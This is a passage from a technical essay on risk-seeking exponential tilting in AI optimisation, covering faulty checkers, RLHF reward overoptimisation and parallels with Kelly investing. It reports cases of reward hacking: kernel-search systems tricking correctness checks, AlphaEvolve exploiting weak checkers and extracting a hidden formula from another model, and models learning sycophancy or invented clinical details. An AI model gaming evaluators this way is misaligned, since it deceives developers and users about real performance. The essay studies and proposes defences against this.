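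The cap applies to each step separately, so it slows a false answer's spread without stopping it. If the model copied the tilted distribution exactly at every step, the false answer's share would rise from 1.6% to 31%, then 88%, then 100%. Actual training steps are smaller but move the model in the same direction. The penalty for departing from the reference policy does little to prevent this. At its usual setting, it subtracts 0.7 from the advantage of an answer that has become a thousand times more likely, while a lone false success starts with an advantage of about 19.

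A false success can also reduce the weight given to a real one. Suppose 62 attempts score 0.5, a genuine improvement scores 0.6, and a worthless answer falsely scores 1. The worthless answer's advantage is 5.4 times that of the genuine improvement at β = 0, 16 times at β = 4, and 54 times under TTT-Discover's limit. Under that limit, the genuine improvement gets 2% of the weight, compared with 31% if the worthless answer had scored 0.5 like the rest.

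### Kernels tuned on the wrong chip

TTT-Discover's kernel tasks are a natural test of training on a partly wrong score, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed kernels on one type of chip during training and judged them on others. For TriMul, they trained only with timings from Nvidia's H100.

| Chip | Best human TriMul kernel (μs) | TTT-Discover (μs) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, used in training | 1,371 | 1,161 |
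| A100 | 4,531 | 2,198 |
| B200 | 1,039 | 914 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,516 | 1,556 |

The kernel beat the best human entry on all four chips, and by more on the A100 and MI300X than on the H100, the chip used in training. The human entries differ from chip to chip, so the larger margins may partly reflect weaker human entries. The contest organisers attributed the kernel's speed mainly to combining operations so that the chip moves less data to and from memory. This helps on all four chips, so maximising the H100 score also improved the scores on the others.

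The second task was MLA decoding, an operation that a language model performs as it generates text. The kernels were meant for the MI300X, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues had to train on Nvidia's H200. On three MI300X machines, the best kernels took 1,669, 1,706 and 1,671 μs, against 1,654, 1,689 and 1,669 μs for the best human entry. No kernel was faster than the human entry by a statistically significant margin, and a different kernel was best on each machine. These kernels mostly relied on settings of an automatic compiler, which may transfer less well between chips than a reduction in memory traffic.

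Even here the wrong score did little harm, since the same number of attempts without training or reuse gave kernels that took about 2,300 μs. This is partly because the finished kernels were timed on an MI300X before the final selection, which corrected some of the error. A kernel also has to compute the right result on any chip, so the H200 score could be inaccurate but couldn't reward a program that did nothing useful. Neither task included a run at β = 0 with the wrong chip, so we can't tell whether a risk-neutral learner would have transferred better.

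### Searches that exploited their evaluators

Scores that reward useless answers have caused much larger errors. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write and improve GPU kernels, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they exploited the evaluation code's memory to avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that such a search can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

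*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later study by Sakana AI, measured how much such faults can matter. It tested a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard benchmark for such kernels, and found an average speedup of 3.13 times. Excluding the tasks with exploitable flaws reduced this to 1.49 times. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, for example because a task's output barely varied with its input.

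*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits programs and keeps the better-scoring ones. Some searches exploited checkers that tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function and could ask simple questions of a second language model that had access to it. The second model was told not to reveal the function, but it sometimes repeated the formula while answering. The best programs then became those that got it to repeat the formula fastest.

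*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes another case with AlphaEvolve. The project needed a quantity that would decrease at every step of a geometric procedure. Some early programs used a count of the objects created so far, which only measured how many steps had passed.

These searches exploited faults because they tried many candidates and kept the highest scores, which is the limit of a very large β. None of them trained a model with an exponential criterion. If one attempt in 10,000 hits a fault that gives the top score, a group of 64 attempts will include one 0.6% of the time, but a run of 25,600 will include one 92% of the time. Setting β to zero in training would not prevent the search from returning such an attempt.

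### Whether risk-neutral training avoids the faults

Models trained with a risk-neutral objective also learn to exploit faulty checkers. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies, distinguish random errors from those that a model can learn to trigger. Random errors mostly slow learning. One model scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with a checker that reversed its verdict on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% after training without errors. But when a checker for arithmetic problems accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. In another study, the checker was a language model, and five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the checker accepted.

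*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares training a model on a faulty checker with training it on an exact score. The model had to explain which features determined a decision, and the faulty checker tested only whether the cited features were sufficient. After 150 steps of ordinary training, the model scored 0.940 by the faulty checker, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. It had learned to cite too many features, for instance eight when only three mattered. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871.

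The effect of training depends heavily on how common false successes are at the start. In simulations for *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the checker initially accepted two thirds of answers. When half of the accepted answers were false, training raised acceptance but lowered correctness from the start. When 30% were false, correctness declined only later, and when 10% were false, it rose throughout the recorded period. This suggests that a positive β should matter most when it shifts training towards hard problems, where false answers make up more of the successes.

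*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds that when a model learns many problems with the same parameters, training suppresses tricks that work on only a few of them and amplifies tricks that work on many. TTT-Discover works on a single problem with a single evaluator, so a fault in that evaluator is likely to affect every group of attempts, and training may not suppress tricks that exploit it.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a comparison across β. It compares GRPO with a method that rewards variety among correct answers, using a checker made to randomly accept some wrong answers. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy and pass@32.

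| Wrong answers accepted | GRPO | Variety-seeking method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.4 / 70.1 | 50.6 / 71.6 |
| 5% | 47.6 / 68.9 | 49.6 / 70.4 |
| 10% | 46.8 / 67.7 | 48.8 / 69.6 |

Both methods lost about two percentage points at the highest error rate, and the variety-seeking one stayed ahead. However, the latter's objective is not exponential, and a model can't learn to trigger random errors, so the result is weak evidence about the more dangerous errors that a model can learn to trigger. No published experiment appears to vary β while keeping a learnable fault fixed. The calculations suggest that with a higher β, a model would learn to exploit rarer faults, and sooner, but ordinary training can lead to the same false answers.

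### Checks on the highest scores

In mathematics, researchers can often recheck the final answer exactly. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes rounding the computer's solution to fractions and recomputing the bound in exact arithmetic. Georgiev and colleagues used a slower, rigorous calculation for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that fits around a corner. They estimated their object's volume at 1.84 and could guarantee at least 1.81, which is still more than the estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for earlier candidates. Such a check keeps false results out of the literature, but it doesn't recover the attempts the search used to exploit the fault.

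Other remedies change the score during the search. Georgiev and colleagues restricted the model that knew the hidden function to answering "yes" or "no". This stopped the leak, though many of the model's answers were wrong. For the kernel tasks, Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that tests each kernel on several inputs and starting conditions. They also used language models to reject faulty kernels before testing on a GPU. On small test sets, these checkers were right 73% to 82% of the time. Kernels they accept must still pass the GPU tests, so their mistakes are less dangerous than if they set the score. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* adds guidance on judging whether a claimed speedup is plausible.

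A cap on scores can also exclude implausible solutions. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) discarded all solutions scoring above 0.015 after its search on a cloud-scheduling task, where the best genuine solutions scored about 0.01 and those that exploited the evaluator typically scored above 0.015. The cap removes the largest false scores, but it would also discard a real breakthrough and keep any exploit with a modest score. *HarnessTTT* (2026) instead adds a critic to catch exploits and leaked information. Its training also favours the highest scores, and the system performs better with this training than with standard GRPO.

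Random audits work less well as β rises. Suppose an honest answer always scores 0.5, while a trick scores 1 unless an audit catches it, in which case it scores 0. If audits catch 90% of tricks, a risk-neutral learner values the trick at 0.1 and prefers honesty, but a learner with β above 4.4 prefers the trick. Lowering the score of a caught trick to −1 raises that threshold only to 4.6, because a risk-seeking learner gives bad outcomes little weight. Catching 99% of tricks raises it to 9.2. Checking the highest-scoring attempt in each group before training on it would be more effective, since the top scores have the most influence. In a run of TTT-Discover's size, that takes 400 checks for 25,600 attempts, plus one more each time an attempt fails its check and the next-best one replaces it.

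## Optimising a learned reward

No program can check whether a letter is tactful or whether a patient will understand a medical explanation. For tasks like these, developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The score is a proxy reward, and its errors can misdirect training as a faulty checker can.

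### Learning a reward from comparisons

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the training data consist of comparisons. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the prompt is a request for the name of South Africa's president. The annotator preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that this might have changed, over one naming Jacob Zuma.

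The reward model gives each answer a score r̂. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer:

1/(1 + exp(−(r̂₁ − r̂₂))).

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% probability of being chosen over it. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Comparisons give information only about differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change these probabilities.

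For each prompt, the language model then looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r̂] − KL(π‖π₀)/β,

where π₀ is the reference policy, usually the same model before this stage of training. The penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of answers on which the reward model learned to judge. A higher β means a weaker penalty.

### A risk-seeking optimum

The penalised objective has the same form as the duality with relative entropy, with the model's own policy in place of helpful chance. Its maximum is therefore

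(1/β) log E_π₀[exp(βr̂)],

the exponential criterion applied to the scores of the reference policy's answers. The policy that reaches it, π_β, is π₀ tilted by exp(βr̂). Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, start from the same optimum to train image generators. Ordinary RLHF thus has a risk-seeking certainty equivalent as its optimum, even if its developers never thought about attitudes to risk.

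Suppose the ticket from the first example is an answer that the reference policy writes 5% of the time. It scores 10, and all other answers score 0. At β = 0.14, the ticket buyer's weight of 17.6% becomes the frequency with which the trained model actually writes the answer. The objective takes an ordinary average over prompts, so it doesn't give easy prompts extra weight. The only possible error is in the score, because the answer may not deserve a 10.

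Under the Bradley–Terry model, training with β = 1 multiplies the ratio of one answer's probability to another's by the predicted odds that an annotator would prefer the first. With β = 3, it multiplies the ratio by the cube of those odds, so a predicted preference of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, increases the ratio by a factor of 729.

### How the true reward responds

Let r be the true reward. Differentiating its average under π_β gives

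d/dβ E[r] = Cov(r, r̂),

where the covariance is over the answers that π_β writes. Weakening the penalty therefore helps as long as higher scores go with better answers among those the trained policy currently produces.

If r and r̂ are jointly normal under the reference policy, tilting shifts their means but leaves their covariance unchanged. The mean true reward rises by β Cov(r, r̂) and the mean proxy reward by β Var(r̂). Suppose r̂ is r plus an independent error, and both r and the error have variance σ². The covariance is then σ² and the proxy's variance is 2σ², so the proxy reward rises twice as much as the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, obtain the same ratio by calculating the expected true reward of an answer with a given proxy score.

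The overstatement in this case is βσ², but the error hasn't lowered the true reward. Training on r itself with the same β would also have raised the true reward by βσ². This is because exp(β(r + error)) is the product of exp(βr) and exp(β × error), so an independent error multiplies the weights of good and bad answers by the same factor on average. This holds for any independent error with a finite average of exp(β × error).

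The error doubles the relative entropy, from β²σ²/2 to β²σ². At a fixed relative entropy, it reduces the gain in true reward by 29%. In the normal case, the error lowers the penalised objective, evaluated with r in place of r̂, by (β/2)Var(r̂ − r), so the loss from a given error grows in proportion to β. When the error and the true reward have equal variances, this loss cancels the whole benefit of training.

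True reward can rise and then fall only if the reward model's errors favour bad answers, so independent error can't explain this pattern. Suppose the reference policy produces an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% and a flawed one 0.1%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

| β | Share of flawed answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
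|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 32% | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.56 | −0.19 |

At first, training mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones. The true reward peaks just below β = 3, where the covariance reaches zero. Beyond that point, training mostly replaces good answers with flawed ones. This pattern is called *reward overoptimisation*.

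### Errors with heavy tails

The independence argument fails if the average of exp(β × error) is infinite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this case and calls a distribution *heavy-tailed* if, for every positive a, exp(ax) times the probability of exceeding x grows without limit as x increases. If the proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, E_π₀[exp(βr̂)] is infinite for every positive β, so the best achievable value is infinite however strong the penalty is.

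Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can reach any average score with as little relative entropy as desired. The construction assumes that scores average zero under the reference policy. For any target c and a threshold t above c, it raises the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t and scales down the rest to compensate, keeping the proportions within each group.

The answers above the threshold contribute more than t × c/t = c to the average score. The contribution of the other answers tends to zero as t grows, so the average score is at least c in the limit.

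Let p be the reference policy's probability of scoring above t. The relative entropy is

(c/t) log((c/t)/p) + (1 − c/t) log((1 − c/t)/(1 − p)).

The second term tends to zero as t grows, and the first is at most (c/t) log(1/p). Because the tail is heavy, p exceeds exp(−at) for any positive a once t is large enough, so the first term is below (c/t) × at = ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the relative entropy tends to zero while the average score stays at c or more.

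For example, suppose the probability of scoring above t is 1/t³ for large t. Raising the average score by 10 takes a relative entropy of about 0.15 with a threshold of 1,000, and 0.0003 with a threshold of a million. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would take a relative entropy of 50.

The true reward hardly changes, because the million-point policy alters only about one answer in 100,000. If the true reward is normally distributed, its average can rise by at most 0.024 standard deviations at a relative entropy of 0.0003.

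The proof assumes that the scores have a finite average and a heavy tail under the reference policy. The true reward must have a light tail for it to gain nothing, but it needn't be independent of the error. Applying the result to a language model also requires that the model's choices alone determine the text, and that the score depends only on the finished text. Both conditions fit RLHF.

Such policies exist by the theorem, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, the score and the relative entropy are more likely to both keep growing, which could still improve the true reward. They are more worried about training that holds the relative entropy at a target, because a model can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme while its other answers get worse.

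They prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Without independence, unbiased scores don't guarantee this. In their counterexample, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has an error with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the very highest scores then belong to answers in that range, so selecting on the score can't push the average true reward far above 1.

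Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers from a chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random text were less clear evidence about the tails. They also searched for text with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have a relative entropy of about 13 but would raise the average score by only about 0.02. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain overoptimisation in models like these, and Kwa and colleagues instead point to errors that depend on the answer's quality.

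Capping the score removes a heavy tail, but the cap can itself be an error if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as a trader's profits are. A trading agent with capped rewards would ignore the largest gains and losses.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring the true reward with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They treated its scores as the true reward and used it to label up to 90,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. On these comparisons they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

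The true reward rose and then fell under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. It followed d(a − bd) for best-of-n and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the relative entropy and a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

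At a given relative entropy, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the true reward. It made training stop earlier along the same true-reward curve, so developers could have got the same benefit by ending an unpenalised run sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Developers can also train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward.

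Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, update the experiment and ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, M comparisons and a relative entropy of at most K can raise a normally distributed true reward by at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the reward's standard deviation and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The permitted relative entropy should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing less wastes data, and allowing more risks overoptimisation.

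They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward reached on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. Without label noise, a curve in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n and for exponential tilting over the sampled answers. But for the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well. If the gain is proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

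### Finding the peak of best-of-n

Best-of-n is also an exponential tilt, but of a different quantity, log u, where u is the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. If there are no ties, the best of n answers has a density of nu^(n−1) in u, which is proportional to exp((n − 1) log u), so β is n − 1. The weight depends only on an answer's rank, so a false score of a million gives an answer no more weight than a score just high enough to rank first.

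In the example with three answers, best-of-n reaches a true reward of 0.91 at about n = 40, compared with a peak of 0.48 for tilting by the score. Under best-of-n, the flawed answer's score of 2 gives it no advantage beyond its rank. By n = 1,000, the flawed answer is usually among the candidates, and the average true reward is −0.26.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) define the *hacking threshold* as the setting beyond which the true reward falls. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find where the derivative of the true reward is zero. It works for best-of-n and two variants. *Soft best-of-n* picks one of the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βr̂). *Best-of-Poisson* draws n at random, which closely approximates the exponential tilt when scores are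 uniformly distributed.

They state a theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough as optimisation increases, whatever the true reward is. That can't be right in general. Suppose answers are worth 1 if they rank by score between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is 0.71 at n = 25, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. Otherwise, a search for a zero derivative may stop at the wrong point.

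In their first experiment, they took 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the proxy's ranking of the top answers. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. They then trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning kept the true reward at its peak in cases where it would otherwise have fallen, and when the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was to ignore it.

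### Caution about the reward

Making β negative would train the model to write low-scoring answers, because the tilted policy would favour them, and would not make training more cautious. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) allows a negative β only for proxies so misleading that their opposite is a better guide. A developer who wants caution has to make training averse to uncertainty about the reward.

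One way is to train several reward models and score each answer by

−(1/b) log(average of exp(−br̂) over the reward models),

with a positive b. The language model then trains on this score with a positive β as usual. The training is risk-averse about which reward model is right while remaining free to favour the answers it considers best. The scores need a common zero point for each prompt, because comparisons don't determine one.

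Suppose five reward models agree on the ordinary and good answers in the example. Four give the rare answer 2.75 and one gives it −1, so its average score is still 2. With b = 1, its cautious score is 0.52. The table shows the average true reward after training at β = 5, depending on which models are right about the rare answer.

| True reward of the rare answer | Training on the average score | Training on the cautious score |
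|---|---|---|
| −1, as one model predicts | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| 2.75, as four models predict | 2.00 | 0.94 |

Caution raises the true reward by 1.14 if the rare answer is flawed and misses an improvement of 1.06 if it is not. If the chance of a flaw is really one in five, caution lowers the expected true reward by 0.62.

More generally, caution can't raise the average true reward if the reward model is already well calibrated. In their theoretical model, Aouad and colleagues let the proxy be the expected true reward given all the comparisons. For any policy based on those comparisons, the expected proxy reward then equals the expected true reward, so the proxy doesn't overstate the true reward on average. In this model, the true reward levels off when the data run out but never falls. Caution helps when reward models are overconfident about the answers that training favours, and the falling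 curves in the experiments suggest they often are.

Disagreement is also a poor warning if the reward models share a mistake. If all five had given the flawed answer a 2, the cautious score would have been 2 as well. Wang and colleagues calculate how much such correlation limits a pool of models. If each model scores the right one of two answers higher by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across questions, a single model is right 84% of the time. Four independent models together are right 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, four models are right only 90% of the time, and adding more models cannot raise this above 92%.

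Their method, a *sharpened logarithmic opinion pool*, adds up the models' scores with weights chosen to maximise the true reward on a small calibration set. A weight can be negative if a model is usually wrong. They tested the method on multiple-choice science questions, pairing a vision-language model with an artificial reward model that favoured wrong answers at a chosen rate. They also tested it on school mathematics with a pool of four language models. The calibrated weights made the results more robust to bad reward models while preserving performance. Like HedgeTune, the method needs some true scores.

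### Choosing caution by the shape of the scores

A developer with only one reward model can be cautious by penalising the *chi-squared divergence* from the reference policy π₀ instead of the relative entropy. For a policy π, this divergence, χ², is the variance of π/π₀ under π₀. If the model's errors have a root-mean-square size of ε under π₀, the average error under π can be as large as ε√(1 + χ²). Penalising χ² therefore guards against the worst reward function consistent with that error size.

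With this penalty, an answer's weight grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 10, exponential weighting favours a score of 1 over a score of 0.5 by a factor of 148, while a linear weight of 1 + βr̂ favours it by a factor of 1.8. This second factor stays below 2 however large β becomes, so a single answer can't dominate, whether its high score is false or deserved.

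*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) chooses between the two for each prompt. It estimates how densely the scores cluster near the maximum. If high scores are rare, it uses nearly exponential weights to find them. If many answers score near the maximum, it moves towards linear weights, because there is less to gain from separating them. Hsu and colleagues call the second case heavy-tailed, but their scores are bounded, so this heavy tail is unrelated to the unbounded errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

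The tests of the adaptive method covered two mathematics benchmarks, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters and up to 1,024 candidate answers per prompt. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. Linear weighting avoided the fall but stopped improving early. The adaptive method generally reached a higher true reward than linear weighting, without the later decline.

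However, we can't tell from the shape of the score distribution whether the highest scores are right. In the example with three answers, the top score is very rare, so the method would shift towards exponential weights and favour the flawed answer. The distribution would be the same if that answer were a rare breakthrough. The estimate of the tail is also noisy with fewer than about 50 answers.

### Labelling the answers that training would favour

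Human labels can settle what the scores alone can't, if they cover the right answers. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which answers experts should label before training. They prove that the loss from error, measured by the penalised true objective, is at most

(β/2) × C × Var(r̂ − r),

where the variance is over the labelled answers, after the developer has used the labels to correct r̂. The factor C is large if the labels rarely cover answers that a trained policy might write often. Labels on the reference policy's typical answers can make the variance small while leaving C enormous.

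Their remedy, *envelope sampling*, starts from the policy that training on the current proxy would produce and gives extra weight to its less probable answers. Suppose a reference policy writes bad answers with probability q, these answers fall into k equally likely kinds, and the proxy overrates them all. If each label corrects only the answer it covers, the number of labels needed to find all the errors is proportional to k log k with envelope sampling and to (k log k)/q when sampling from the reference policy.

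In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. Before tilting, the model was wrong 3.1% of the time. The proxy rewarded agreement with the user, so an exact tilt at β = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the reference policy's answers, the error rate was still above 33%. With 256 labels from envelope sampling, it was 2.1%.

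The other experiment trained a model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The proxy, a language model that graded completeness, also rewarded invented vital signs such as blood pressure readings. A stronger language model stood in for expert reviewers and labelled eight notes, and another model used these labelled notes to rewrite the grading instructions.

| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
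|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After training, labels on the reference policy's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, labels from envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Quality rose by only 0.007 over the untrained model, so most of the benefit came from preventing harm. Envelope sampling uses the overoptimised policy to find the proxy's mistakes, much as an optimistic explorer discovers that a reward is false by pursuing it. With envelope sampling, the expert sees the bad answers before any user does.

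## Which results about wealth hold for a learned reward

A higher β makes an investor hold more of an asset that looks good and makes a trained language model give high-scoring answers more often. If the estimate behind either choice is wrong, a higher β makes the mistake larger. Results about investors might therefore also hold for learned rewards, but the seven cases differ in where the error lies and who finds out about it.

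| Case | What the exponential tilts | Where the error lies | Is the truth observed? | What limits the tilt | Which β loses more on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gamble | Chances of each payoff | A false prize or disaster | Only if the agent takes the gamble | The largest payoff in the model | Positive for false prizes, negative for false disasters |
| Linear control | Noise | Dynamics, actuator or noise strength | Yes, through the state | A reward that can't exceed zero | Positive if the system is less stable than modelled |
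| Investing | Market returns | Expected return | Yes, but decades of prices leave doubt | A leverage limit | Positive |
| Learned simulator | Simulated transitions | Regions with little data | Not while planning | Fixed dynamics or a penalty on disagreement | Positive in worked examples, mixed in experiments |
| Exploration | Beliefs about the model | Untried options | Usually, after a trial | Data that reduce uncertainty | Negative if trials are safe and visible |
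| One best solution | The model's answers | The checker | Only if someone rechecks | A limit on relative entropy per step | Probably a higher positive β, but untested |
| Learned reward | The model's answers | The reward model | Only through new labels | The penalty for leaving the reference policy | A higher positive β |

Investing is the natural place to look for results about learned rewards because both problems involve choosing an amount. An investor chooses how much of the asset to hold, and training determines how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

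### An exact match for normal distributions

Each answer has a column vector a of features, such as its accuracy and length. Suppose that under the reference policy a is normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The true reward is w'a, but the reward model has learned the weights w + e instead of w. The calculation below is original but uses only standard facts about normal distributions.

Tilting the reference policy by exp(β(w + e)'a) leaves its covariance unchanged and moves its mean to

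d = βΣ(w + e).

The relative entropy of this move is ½d'Σ⁻¹d. The true reward minus 1/β times the relative entropy is therefore

βw'Σ(w + e) − ½β(w + e)'Σ(w + e) = ½βw'Σw − ½βe'Σe.

The first term on the right is what training would have achieved with the correct weights. The second is the loss of (β/2)Var(r̂ − r) already given for normal rewards, written in terms of the weights, so the error costs

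½βe'Σe.

*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) contains an identity that gives the same answer in one step. The loss in the penalised objective equals 1/β times the relative entropy between the trained policy and the best one. Here both policies are normal with covariance Σ, and their means differ by βΣe, so the relative entropy is ½β²e'Σe and the loss is ½βe'Σe.

For example, suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 and length a standard deviation of 2. The true reward depends only on accuracy, with a weight of 1, but the reward model also gives length a weight of 0.5. At β = 1, training raises accuracy by 1 and length by 2. The true reward rises by 1 and the relative entropy is also 1, so the penalised objective is zero. With the correct weights, the objective would have been 0.5. The loss is therefore 0.5, which matches the formula's ½ × 0.5² × 4. At β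 = 2 the loss is 1.

The investor's loss was e²/(2(1 − β)σ²). In both formulas, the loss is half the squared error times the agent's response, which is how far it moves per unit of believed advantage. The investor's response is 1/((1 − β)σ²), which falls as volatility rises. The trained policy's response is βΣ, which grows as the reference policy's answers become more varied.

The investor's β and the training β are on different scales. Setting the training β equal to 1/(1 − β), where β is the investor's, pairs investor values of −1, 0 and 0.5 with training values of 0.5, 1 and 2. The cautious investor corresponds to training with a strong penalty, and every investor with β below 1 corresponds to some positive training β.

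Kan and Zhou's results about data also hold for a learned reward. Suppose a developer estimates N weights from the scores of M answers by the reference policy, where each score has noise of variance s² and M is much larger than N. The expected loss is then about βs²N/(2M). Like the investor's expected loss of N/(2(1 − β)T), it doesn't depend on the true weights or Σ. Measured by the penalised objective, training beats the reference policy on average if s²N/M is less than w'Σw, the variance of the true reward across the reference policy's answers. This condition doesn't depend on β, and neither does the number of years of data an investor needs.

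Fractional Kelly has an exact counterpart too. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) calls it a very effective remedy for overbetting. For a learned reward, the best correction multiplies the scores by

w'Σw/(w'Σw + s²N/M),

which is the same as reducing β by that factor. With a true reward variance of 1, noise variance of 4, 100 weights and 1,000 answers, the factor is about 0.7.

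The investor's infinite expected utility reappears if training is optimistic about the reward model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the exponential to uncertainty about the score itself. For a normally distributed score with mean μ and variance σ², the optimistic version scores an answer at μ + βσ²/2 and the cautious version at μ − βσ²/2. In an example with one feature, the feature has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and its weight is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.5. At β = 1, the optimistic version moves the policy 33% further than training on the average score would, and the cautious version moves it 20% less far. At β = 2, the optimistic version has no best policy. Ordinary training uses a single score or an average of several, so it avoids this problem.

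### What the penalty stands for

In the example with accuracy and length, the true reward rises by 1 whether or not the reward model overrates length, so the whole loss is extra relative entropy. A Kelly investor's quadratic term is growth lost to compounding, which directly reduces the investor's wealth, but relative entropy doesn't directly harm users. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, give another reason to stay near the reference policy besides the reward model's errors, which is that large changes can destroy abilities the reward doesn't capture. The formula measures real harm only to the extent that the relative entropy penalty approximates such damage.

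If a developer fixes the relative entropy instead of β, training on the wrong weights does reduce the gain in true reward. At a relative entropy of 0.5, the true reward rises by 0.71 with the wrong weights and by 1 with the correct ones, because part of the relative entropy comes from changing length.

The usual argument for Kelly's rule also depends on compounding. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* discusses 100 flips of a fair coin, where heads triples the stake and tails loses it. Staking a quarter of current wealth on each flip gives the fastest growth, and multiplies wealth by about 360 if 50 flips land heads. The essay argues that the best plan for 50 heads is not necessarily close to the best in general, so the case for Kelly's rule depends on valuing the logarithm of wealth. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* instead treats Kelly's rule and expectation maximization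 as answers to different classes of problem.

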